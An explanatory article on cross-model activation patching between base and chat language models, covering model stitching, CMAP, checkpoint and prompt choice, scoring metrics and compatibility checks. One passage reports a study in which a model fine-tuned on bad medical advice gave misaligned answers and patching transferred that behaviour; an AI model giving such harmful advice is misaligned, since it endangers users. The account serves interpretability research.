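# Cross-model activation patching between base and chat models

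## Base models, chat models and what it means to patch one into the other

Cross-model activation patching is a technique for finding where in a neural network a trained behaviour arises. A researcher runs two versions of a language model on the same text, copies some internal states from one version into the other partway through the computation, and looks at how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a network does by how its parts work.

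A base model has only been pretrained. It has learned to predict the next word over a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into a chat model, which answers as an assistant. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues; preference optimization, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers; and reinforcement learning. These stages change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but normally not its architecture. The chat model has the same number of layers as its base model, and they have the same width, so a state from one model fits into the other.

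In an invented example, both models receive the prompt "Should the voting age be 16? Answer Yes or No. Answer:". The base model gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 20%, and spreads the rest over other continuations. The chat model gives "Yes" 8% and "No" 72%. Each model's preference can be summarized by the answer log-odds, which is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This is +0.41 for the base model and −2.20 for the chat model. The question is at which layers, and at which words of the prompt, the two models' computations diverged enough to change the answer.

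The base model's +0.41 is a reference point and may not reflect an opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three base models picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions in every question set, so the paper excludes their answers from its analysis of values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked stances through the stages of post-training and found that preference optimization on two popular datasets hardly changed the mix of supporting, neutral and opposing answers that SFT had established. That finding concerns when stances change during training. It doesn't show where in the network the change is located, which is what patching investigates.

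### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position. An embedding table turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer of the model then updates these vectors in turn. OLMo 2 7B, an open model often used in this kind of work, has 32 layers.

The vector at a position, as it passes up through the stack, is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the update for layer $l$ as

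$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l)).$$

Here row $t$ of $Z_l$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$. Norm rescales each row. Attn is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. It lets the row for position $t$ draw only on positions 1 to $t$. MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each row separately.

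After the last layer, $L$, a final normalization rescales the vector at the last position, and an output matrix turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probability of each possible next token, including "Yes" and "No".

The model produces its answer at the last position, so attention must move whatever the model has computed about the words "voting age" to that position, either directly or through the positions in between. A state is therefore identified by its layer and position, and a patch has to specify both.

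### Patching with one model and with two

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from an earlier run on a different input. Other names for it are causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and in the second, "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the state at one layer and one position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere.

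Cross-model patching keeps the prompt fixed and varies the model. The donor, $D$, is the model that supplies the states, and the recipient, $R$, is the model that continues running with them. We choose a layer $k$ and a set of positions $P$, then run the experiment as follows.

1. Run $D$ on the prompt $x$ and save its residual stream after layer $k$, $Z^D_k$.
2. Run $R$ on the same prompt up to and including layer $k$, which gives $Z^R_k$.
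3. For every position in $P$, overwrite the row of $Z^R_k$ with the corresponding row of $Z^D_k$. Leave the other rows alone.
4. Let $R$ carry on through layers $k+1$ to $L$ and its own output step, and read off the answer log-odds.

The resulting computation is a hybrid. The transfer share measures how far its output has moved from the recipient's toward the donor's. It equals the patched value minus the recipient value, divided by the donor value minus the recipient value. In the voting-age example, if the chat model is the donor and the patched base model has log-odds of −0.90, the share is (−0.90 − 0.41) / (−2.20 − 0.41), or about one half.

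When both models run on the same prompt, the saved states can differ from the recipient's own only because the weights below the patch differ, so the wording of the prompt cannot explain an effect. But this method adds the assumption that the recipient's upper layers can use a state from another model, and that assumption needs a separate test.

### Why patching every position amounts to joining two networks

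Suppose $P$ contains every position of the prompt. Write $E_M$ for the embedding step of model $M$, $F^M_l$ for its layer $l$ and $O_M$ for its output step. The unpatched model is a chain of functions, which apply from right to left:

$$M(x) = O_M \circ F^M_L \circ \cdots \circ F^M_1 \circ E_M(x).$$

The chain works because layer $l$ takes the table $Z_{l-1}$ as its input and nothing else from the run. The equations that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give for GPT models have the same form: attention at layer $l$ is a function of the states after layer $l-1$, at the current position and the earlier ones. So once step 3 has overwritten the whole table, no trace remains of what the recipient computed in its first $k$ layers. The table is now the donor's, and the donor's table is $F^D_k \circ \cdots \circ F^D_1 \circ E_D(x)$. Put this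 into the remaining steps and the patched output is

$$O_R \circ F^R_L \circ \cdots \circ F^R_{k+1} \circ F^D_k \circ \cdots \circ F^D_1 \circ E_D(x).$$

Stitching joins the donor's embedding and first $k$ layers to the recipient's remaining layers and output step. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) treats it as the special case of patching that replaces the full residual stream at all positions. This means the code can be checked easily by comparing the result of patching saved states with that of a single model assembled from the two sets of weights. The results should match up to rounding error, and if they don't, there is a bug.

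The identity is easy to break. If the patch omits even one position, such as a special token at the start of the prompt, later positions can still attend to the recipient's state there, so the hybrid is no longer exactly the donor's lower layers joined to the recipient's upper layers. The identity also covers only the first token after the prompt. In a longer answer, each new token occupies a new position and passes through the recipient's lower layers unless the experimenter patches that position too. The identity also fails for patches of single components, such as the output of one attention head, because the rest of the residual stream is still the recipient's.

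In ordinary one-model patching, replacing the activations at every position would be pointless. The layers above the patch are identical in both runs, so the patched run would reproduce the source prompt's answer exactly, whichever layer is patched. Doing this between two models is informative because the layers above the patch also differ.

A layer sweep repeats the patch at each layer in turn, and the identity implies what the result should be at both ends. At $k = 0$, the hybrid takes only the embeddings from the donor and all its layers from the recipient, so the transfer share must be close to 0 if post-training has barely altered the embedding table. At $k = L$, all the layers come from the donor and only the final normalization and output matrix come from the recipient, so the share must be close to 1 if post-training has barely altered those either. Laubrock checked both ends on models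 from successive stages of post-training, using $d'$, a signal detection measure of how well a model's answers separate two classes of text. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's $d'$ was within 0.05 of that of the unstitched model it should match, and the largest difference was 0.12.

Any two models with nearly equal embeddings and output steps will produce a curve that climbs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, for any behaviour on which they differ, so only the shape in between is informative. The hybrids for $k-1$ and $k$ differ only in layer $k$, which has the recipient's weights in the first and the donor's in the second. By the identity, the change in log-odds between them is therefore exactly the effect of swapping that layer's weights, with the donor's layers below it and the recipient's above. The height of the curve at $k$ reflects everything the donor does up to that depth.

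### From stitched image classifiers to language models

Stitching is older than patching in language models, and was first done with networks that had less in common than a base model and its chat version. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, put the first layers of one image classifier under the upper layers of another, AlexNet, and called the results "Franken-CNNs". When the layers were joined directly, the hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images. With a small trained layer at the junction to translate between the two networks, the error fell to 43% for a join after the first convolutional layer, the same as for intact AlexNet, and to 50% or 65% for a join after the fifth, depending on which images the lower network had been trained on.

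*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) generalized model stitching and explained that joining two networks directly can fail even when they compute the same features, because they may store those features in a different order. With a simple trained layer in between, networks that had started from different random weights could be joined with an increase in error of at most 3%. Lower layers from a network trained on more data also improved a weaker network. A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so there is no obvious reason for its features to be in a different order, and work on such pairs usually omits the trained layer.

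Patching in language models came from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the direct effect of a treatment from its effect through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find which parts of the network contributed to the difference, they kept the nurse prompt and set a single neuron or attention head to the value it had under the "man" prompt.

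Meng and colleagues extended this to a full grid of layers and positions. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that GPT-2 XL tended to stop predicting the right answer, and then restored the original state at one layer and position at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the state at layer 15 of the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points. Layer sweeps between models reuse this grid.

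### CMAP: patching a fine-tuned model into its base

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) named cross-model activation patching (CMAP) in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to know why training a model on arithmetic makes it better at tracking which object is in which box, a task that looks unrelated. A prompt lists seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and ends "Box F contains the", so the correct next word is "apple". Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.14. The base model, Llama-7B, reached 0.66. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, both reached 0.82. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on user conversations, reached 0.67.

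Two results preceded the patching. The first was a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that solves the task on its own as well as the full model does. With all other heads replaced by their average output, the same 72 heads recovered 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's. The second result was an explanation of what the heads do. Some detect the position of the right object in the list, others transmit that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the Value Fetchers, uses it to look up the object. The groups had the same roles in all four models.

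Prakash and colleagues then used CMAP to find which of these steps had improved. They ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the fine-tuned model's head outputs into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Patching the Value Fetcher outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model. Patching the heads that transmit positions also gave a substantial gain. Because the two models shared the same circuit with the same division of labour, and the base model could use the improved outputs directly, they concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

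I would put the conclusion a little more weakly. The circuits found from scratch in Goat and FLoat had 175 heads each, and Goat's shares only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit when the overlaps are added up group by group. So fine-tuning brought many more heads into the circuit, even if they do the same jobs.

The Value Fetchers also sit at the end of the circuit, so their outputs in the fine-tuned model already include any improvements from earlier heads. Sun and colleagues warn that a component can look decisive in a patching experiment because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, even when the change from training is in other weights. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from both the added heads and the shared ones.

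For chat models, the study is more useful for its method than for its results. Vicuna was the only one of the three fine-tuned models trained on conversations, and its accuracy was one point above the base model's, so there was almost no improvement for patching to transfer. Prakash and colleagues report CMAP only for the two arithmetic models, and they say that one task and three models cannot show whether the pattern is typical.

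Later work patched whole layers instead of single heads. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces one layer's hidden states in a base model with those of its preference-tuned version, or the reverse, and treats the change in the log probability gap between a preferred and a rejected answer as that layer's causal contribution. But if the hidden states are the residual stream at every position, the stitching identity implies that the effect of patching at layer $k$ comes from the donor's first $k$ layers together. The contribution of layer $k$'s own weights is then the difference between the effects of patching at layer $k$ and at layer $k-1$.

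## Choosing the checkpoints, the prompt and the score

The curve from a layer sweep shows how two particular models differ on one prompt, as measured by one score. A bad choice of models, prompt or score can still produce a smooth curve, so it helps to check these choices on the unpatched models first.

### Checkpoints from each stage of post-training

Many developers publish only a base model and a final chat model. The two differ by the combined effect of every stage of post-training, and a patch from one into the other can carry any part of that effect. *Alignment is Localized* tries to locate the effects of preference optimization and labels its patches as going from a DPO model into a base model. But the models are Llama-3.2-1B and its final Instruct version, which the paper describes as the product of supervised fine-tuning. Its finding that the middle layers matter most could therefore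 reflect either kind of training. Even this comparison is impossible for some chat models because their developers never released the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, notes that this is the case for Qwen 3 32B.

A few open families come with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, for every stage.

| Model | Checkpoints in training order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | base, SFT, DPO, final (reinforcement learning) |
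| Tülu 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B base, SFT, DPO, final (reinforcement learning) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final (charter alignment) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | base, SFT, DPO, final (reinforcement learning) |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO, final (reinforcement learning) |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | base, reinforcement learning |

The order of the stages differs between model families and sometimes within one. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a last stage that aligns the 8B model, but not the 70B model, with a published charter of principles.

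With these checkpoints, an experimenter can score every stage without patching and see where the behaviour changes. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. On summaries of textbook chapters, the d′ of OLMo 2 was −0.12 for the base model, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 at the end of training. Apertus 1.5 fell from +0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and then stayed near zero. The pair to patch here is therefore base and SFT, since the later stages changed the weights but barely affected this behaviour. But the change can come later. On short chat messages, OLMo 3 Instruct was at −0.09 after SFT and didn't fall to −0.30 until the DPO stage.

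Checkpoint names can be misleading. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between risky options, points out that the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Instruct was trained from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think, so comparing it with the base model measures the effect of two rounds of SFT. On Laubrock's newspaper texts, d′ was +0.60 for the base model, +0.08 after Think SFT and −0.28 after Instruct SFT. More than half of the drop that seems to come from Instruct SFT had already occurred after Think SFT.

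Even a clean sequence of checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and uses its own data. For this reason, Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, plots the Tülu 3 checkpoints as a connected series and does not attribute the changes between them to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning alone. A stage-wise comparison can show that a change appeared during DPO, but not that DPO would have caused it from a different starting point or with different data.

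Open training data can help with the second part. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, but none to judge whether a text was AI-written. SFT had improved the model's judgments of negated statements and worsened most of its judgments of authorship. This fits the idea that judgments improve when the data contain examples of them, but a keyword search can't establish the cause.

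### A prompt that both models can read

A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Only the chat model has learned to answer after these tokens. If one model reads the template and the other reads bare text, the states at the same position come from different tokens, and the prompts may differ in length. Both models must therefore receive identical tokens, so one of them has to work in a format that doesn't suit it.

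The usual choice is to give both models a plain prompt, which presents the text and the question and ends in a cue such as "Answer:". Laubrock calls comparisons clean when both models get the same plain prompt, and confounded when the chat model gets its template instead. For OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries, post-training lowered d′ by 0.32 on the plain prompt, but by only 0.04 when the final model used its own template. The template version also had a system message, an opening instruction to the model, so this gap is not due to the special tokens alone.

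The plain prompt takes the chat model out of the format in which people use it and removes the template tokens, which may carry part of the behaviour. A behaviour that appears only inside the template will not appear in the experiment.

Giving both models the template restores those tokens but adds another difference, because only the chat model has learned what they mean. A patch may then transfer the information that it is the assistant's turn to answer, along with whatever the chat model computes from the question. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) avoids this by using chat models as its "base" models and fine-tuning them further on narrow tasks, so both models in each comparison have learned the template. Its results therefore concern the added fine-tuning, not the step from a pretrained model to an assistant.

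Templates that leave room for reasoning can also misalign tokens. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) patched between prompts in a single model. They chose a model without a thinking mode so that no reasoning block would shift the token positions. Laubrock used reasoning models but left the reasoning block empty and closed it, so the next word is the answer. The Apertus 1.5 template has a thinking setting, which the experimenter has to hold constant.

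A third approach lets each model generate its own history, the text that precedes the scored position. This keeps each model closer to its normal behaviour, but because the histories differ, a difference in scores may come from what the models wrote earlier as well as from how they process it. The positions also no longer match for patching. Zhou used separately generated histories as a check on a shared plain prompt, and measured how much more effective the chat model's late layers are on its own earlier states than on the base model's. The difference was +1.68 logits (token scores from the output matrix) with the shared prompt, +1.51 after chat-model histories and +1.49 after base-model histories. The effect in that study did not depend on the shared plain prompt, but another behaviour might.

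Base models often fail to give a direct answer. Worked examples in the prompt can help, but they also introduce their own conventions, such as formatting. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave base models three examples in two versions, one with lists and Markdown emphasis and one without, to separate the effect of formatting from that of content. Examples can also change the behaviour under study. In Laubrock's experiments, 16 labelled examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 model conditions on the short chats.

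For most purposes, the best main condition is to give both models the plain prompt. The unpatched chat model should also be run in its template to check that the behaviour exists there too. The effect should also be checked across different wordings of the prompt. Laubrock tested three prompts on 18 combinations of model and text type. Post-training lowered d′ on average with each prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations showed a decrease with all three. A sweep on one of the other ten would locate a change that depends on the prompt's wording.

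### Answer log-odds

Suppose the permitted answers are "Yes" and "No". Each has several spellings, for instance with and without a leading space. If $A$ is the set of spellings of the first answer and $B$ that of the second, the answer log-odds on prompt $x$ are

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid x) - \log \sum_{b \in B} P(b \mid x).$$

Laubrock also includes the probability that the word ends there, since a token such as "No" could be the start of "Nothing". The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their conditional probabilities.

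Models often favour the option listed first or last in the prompt. When Laubrock asked the OLMo 2 base model about the short chats, it answered "AI" for 89% of the texts with one order of the options and for 0% with the other. Running both orders and averaging the two log-odds cancels a constant preference for a position. For example, a hypothetical item that scores +1.2 in one order and −0.8 in the other has an average score of +0.2. A patching experiment has to patch both versions of the prompt before averaging. An order effect that varies with the content of the question can remain after averaging.

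Log-odds don't measure how likely the two answers are in absolute terms. Probabilities of 60% and 30% give +0.69, and so do 0.2% and 0.1%, where the model is almost certain to write something else. Laubrock therefore excluded conditions from statistical comparisons if the two answers together had a probability below 30%. The base models of Gemma 3 4B and 12B fell below this threshold on the negated statements, at 18% and 25%. Laubrock later patched them anyway, marking this as an exception.

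The minimum should apply to the patched runs too, because a patch can wreck the output and still change which answer is more likely. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) patched between two prompts in one model and counted a change of answer only if the permitted answers kept at least 30% of the probability. Under this rule, inserting a random vector of matched size changed the answer in only about 2% of cases. The 30% threshold is a convention, and reporting the permitted answers' total probability at each layer is more informative than reporting only whether it met the threshold.

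The score measures one forced choice at one position. If the model were writing freely, it might refuse, qualify its answer or argue for the opposite, and the log-odds would not reflect this.

### Whole replies and first disagreements

*Alignment is Localized* instead scores 80 pairs of complete replies by the margin $\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. This suits behaviours that don't fit into one word, and DPO trains on a closely related margin. But the log probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so longer replies have lower values and small differences add up. At layer 9, the average effect of patching was about 160 nats (natural-log units). A difference of 0.8 nats on each of 200 tokens would produce that, and it could come from style or formatting throughout the reply. Dividing by length reduces the problem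 but doesn't show which tokens matter. The margin also compares two texts that somebody else wrote, so it can rise steeply while the model remains very unlikely to write either.

Zhou takes the tokens to score from the models' own predictions. Both models start from the same plain prompt, and at each step the experimenter takes the most likely next token from each. If the two tokens match, the experimenter adds that token to the text and repeats the step. At the first disagreement, the chat model's token is $t^+$ and the base model's is $t^-$, and the score is the logit of $t^+$ minus the logit of $t^-$. The text up to that point is identical for both models, so every position can still be patched. The method also works for nearly any prompt. In each of five pairs of base and chat models, 600 prompts yielded between 586 and 600 usable disagreements.

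The rule selects for positions where the models differ strongly. Zhou's effect was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The chosen tokens may also have little to do with the behaviour of interest. For example, both models might start their answer to the voting-age question with "The", after which one continues with "voting" and the other with "question". This disagreement has no bearing on the voting age.

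A single token on which the two models disagree can affect the rest of a reply. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhou forced either the chat model's token or the base model's token at the first disagreement about content, then let the chat model finish. Meta's Llama chat model reached the right answer in 74.9% of cases after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's. The final Tülu 3 model did so in 80.9% and 78.4% of cases, respectively. However, this experiment did not involve a patched model writing freely.

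Measuring free-running text requires sampling. Loos and Eberle drew 20 completions for each prompt and counted how many showed the behaviour. On Qwen2.5, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model gave none. Patching the fine-tuned model's stored attention states into the original model at all tokens raised its rate to 4.8%. A behaviour this rare may never appear in the most likely token. Sampling also exposes damage that a one-word score would miss, such as the 17 to 41% of completions that collapsed into repetition in one condition. Sampling is slower and noisier than reading log-odds, so a reasonable compromise is to sweep all layers with log-odds and sample text at a few of them.

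### Drift towards one answer and changes of order

A patch can push every item towards "False", or it can change which items the model considers more likely to be true. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgments, measures these separately. Take items from two classes, such as true and false statements, and let $s$ be the log-odds of "True". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher $s$ than a randomly chosen false one. Sensitivity is

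$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into the matching value of the standard normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 means that the scores don't separate the classes, and a negative value means that they order them the wrong way round. The criterion,

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

describes the bias towards one answer. $H$ is the share of true statements and $F$ the share of false statements that the model calls "True", taking $s > 0$ as "True". A positive $c$ is a bias towards "False". To avoid infinite values when $H$ or $F$ is 0 or 1, a standard correction adds half an item to each count and one item to each total.

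With invented log-odds for six statements, the two kinds of change look like this.

| | Before | Drift | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.9, +0.4, −0.3 | −1.1, −1.6, −2.3 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.8 |
| False statements | +0.2, −0.1, −0.8 | −1.8, −2.1, −2.8 | +0.9, +0.4, −0.3 |
| Mean log-odds | +0.05 | −1.95 | +0.05 |
| d′ | +1.08 | +1.08 | −1.08 |
| Criterion c | 0 | +1.15 | 0 |

Drift subtracts 2 from every item's score. Every item now scores as false, but seven of the nine pairs are still in the right order, so d′ stays the same. Reordering swaps the scores of the two classes, which reverses the sign of d′ and leaves the mean unchanged. A uniform bias cannot reverse d′, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

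Real models can show both at once. Laubrock gave the Apertus base model negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The model was strongly biased toward "False", which it answered almost every time (criterion 3.0), and it also tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones (d′ = −0.88). After SFT, d′ reached 4.54, the highest value possible on the test.

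To check that the measures of sensitivity and bias vary independently in practice, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. This should change only the bias. The criterion moved in the expected direction in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both percentages. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The two measures are therefore largely but not completely independent, and a patching effect of 0.1 in d′ deserves little weight.

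Sensitivity (d′) is also useful for comparing checkpoints because it doesn't depend on the scale of the log-odds. The post-trained models in Laubrock's study generally gave more extreme log-odds, with a standard deviation within a class of texts of 0.61 to 2.89 nats, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the base models. A patch that only stretches the scale will change the log-odds of individual items a lot, but not d′. However, d′ has a ceiling that depends on the number of items (3.64 for 100 pairs), and a model at the ceiling can suffer some damage before d′ falls. Calculating d′ also requires two classes of items, which attitude questions without a correct answer don't supply by themselves.

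### The transfer share and when not to use it

In symbols, the transfer share for any score $s$ is

$$T = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_R}{s_D - s_R}.$$

Thavarasa and Sukumar use the same ratio for two prompts in one model and call it fraction-of-swing recovery. The share can fall below 0 or above 1, which means that the hybrid lies outside the range of the two unpatched models.

The share becomes unreliable when the two models' scores are close, because any error in the patched score is divided by the gap between them. In an invented example, the recipient scores +0.40 on two questions. On question A the donor scores −1.60 and the patched model −0.60, so the share is −1.00 / −2.00 = 0.5. On question B the donor scores +0.30 and the patched model +0.35, which also gives 0.5. If the patched scores vary by 0.10 in either direction, the share ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 on A but from −0.5 to 1.5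 on B, where the same error has 20 times the effect. An error of this size is realistic. Laubrock found that results for the same unpatched model on an item could differ by up to 0.10 nats between two types of GPU, and so compared each sweep only with unpatched runs from the same hardware.

Averaging the per-item shares gives unstable shares as much weight as the rest, so it is safer to average the scores first and divide once. If the patched score on B is +0.25, the two shares are 0.5 and 1.5 and their mean is 1.0, but the ratio of the averaged differences is 0.55. Averaging the scores first doesn't help if the items move in opposite directions. In the reordering example above, the two models have equal mean log-odds, so the share is undefined even though every item has changed. The share of the difference in d′ would still work there.

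Before a sweep, the experimenter should therefore compute a confidence interval for $s_D - s_R$ by resampling the items, keeping items from the same source together. If the interval includes zero, there is no reliable change to locate. Laubrock did not search for the origin of a change on true and false statements about diverse facts, because post-training had changed those answers too little in every model. If the gap is small but reliable, the experimenter should show the raw patched scores next to the shares and mark the scores of both unpatched models on the same plot.

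## Checking that one model can read the other's internal states

If the recipient's upper layers can't use the donor's states, the patched score will be off for reasons unrelated to where the behaviour arises. Several checks test for this, and each catches a different kind of failure.

### Why related models should share coordinates

A residual stream state is a list of several thousand numbers in an arbitrary order. Suppose someone reorders the coordinates of a model's residual stream, then reorders the rows and columns of every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. The new model gives the same output as the old one on every prompt. In many architectures, the same is true if they rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match. But if they patched a state from the new model into the old one, the old model's next layer would receive the wrong number in almost every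 position.

Two models that developers trained separately start from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in both. They may still place the same texts near each other. Wolfram and Schein (2025) took 2,048 web texts and found, for each one, the ten others with the most similar states (*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*). For one text, seven of the ten were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Joining two such models still requires a learned adapter, like the trained layer that Bansal and colleagues put at the junction. The adapter may learn part of the task itself, in which case the hybrid's success is not due to the donor's states alone.

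A chat model inherits its base model's coordinates, and post-training is unlikely to reorder them because that wouldn't improve the model's predictions. This is a good reason to expect the two models to be compatible, but it doesn't prove that they are. Post-training changes the layers that write to the residual stream together with the layers that read from it. If the lower layers start to write some information in a new direction, the chat model's upper layers can adapt, while the base model's upper layers stay as they were. The chat model then works normally, and the mismatch only appears in a hybrid of the two models. The size of the mismatch has to be measured for each pair of models.

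### Self-patching and the ends of the sweep

The simplest check involves only one model. The experimenter records its states, writes them back at the same layer and positions, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. The two outputs must be identical. Zhou ran the unpatched models through the same code as the hybrids, and the logits matched exactly in every retained record.

Two runs match exactly only if they use the same arithmetic. To speed up a related experiment, Laubrock reused stored computations for most of the prompt. In a check, 102 scores computed this way differed from those of the full computation by up to 0.06 nats. Rounding in half precision can cause differences of this size, but much larger ones suggest a bug.

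Self-patching catches errors such as restoring a state at the wrong layer or shifting all positions by one. It can also expose stale attention keys and values, the stored vectors that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, if they come from a different run. Zhou avoids this problem by discarding the stored vectors and recomputing the whole sequence, so that the upper layers compute keys and values from the patched states.

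A self-patching test can pass even if the patch never takes effect, since the output is unchanged. It can also pass if the code both saves and restores states one layer higher than its labels say. Because the states are the model's own, self-patching cannot detect any incompatibility between two models.

Laubrock's hybrids matched the unpatched models at both ends of the sweep. This comparison can detect a patch that does nothing, because the hybrid can't reach the donor's score at the top if the donor's states never arrive. It can also detect code that confuses donor and recipient. However, at both ends the states cross over either before the first layer or after the last one, so the comparison doesn't show whether a middle layer can use a state from another model.

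A mismatch at the top end can come from the recipient's output step rather than a bug. Zhou removes differences in the output step by applying the chat model's output step to every hybrid. Using the base model's output step instead changed the main effect described above only from 1.680 to 1.704 logits.

### Perplexity of the hybrids

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

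$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Laubrock measured perplexity on 40 texts for every stitched model, and it ranged from 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and from 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. The best and worst stitched models therefore differ by only 0.11 nats per token for Apertus and 0.14 for OLMo 2. If the upper layers had received scrambled coordinates, perplexity would have been higher by orders of magnitude.

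Perplexity is a good test for gross damage, but it can miss damage to one particular judgment because it averages over many tokens unrelated to it. One of Laubrock's fluent hybrids had the first 8 layers of the Apertus SFT model below the base model's upper layers. On the textbook summaries, it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.39, compared with 0.68 for the base model and 0.83 for the SFT model. Perplexity is therefore no substitute for measuring that probability. The unpatched models' perplexities on the same texts are also needed, because post-training can itself make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

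### Similarity of activations

Another approach is to compare the states directly. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the states of one model and $Y$ those of the other, with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

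where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way. It doesn't change if someone rotates one of the two spaces. This makes it useful for comparing unrelated networks, but it is a real weakness here: a rotated copy of a model has a CKA of 1 with the original, and a direct patch between them would fail.

Laubrock compared base and post-trained checkpoints on the 238 textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, CKA at the text positions was between 0.97 and 0.999 across layers. At the answer position it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, with medians between 0.65 and 0.85. The Gemma 3 models had changed much more. Their CKA at the text positions ranged from 0.42 to 0.99, with the largest changes in the middle of the network. Their medians at the answer position were 0.20 to 0.31.

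The values near 1 are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because CKA is biased upward when there are few texts and many dimensions. For two sets of independent random vectors, with $n$ texts and $d$ dimensions, its expected value is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.94 for 238 texts and 4,000 dimensions. This happens because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so both sets appear to have the same arrangement, with all texts equally far apart. Real states vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so the bias is smaller but hard to predict. The experimenter can estimate it by shuffling the order of the texts in one model and computing CKA again. Using more texts reduces the bias. With 40,000 texts, the formula gives 0.09.

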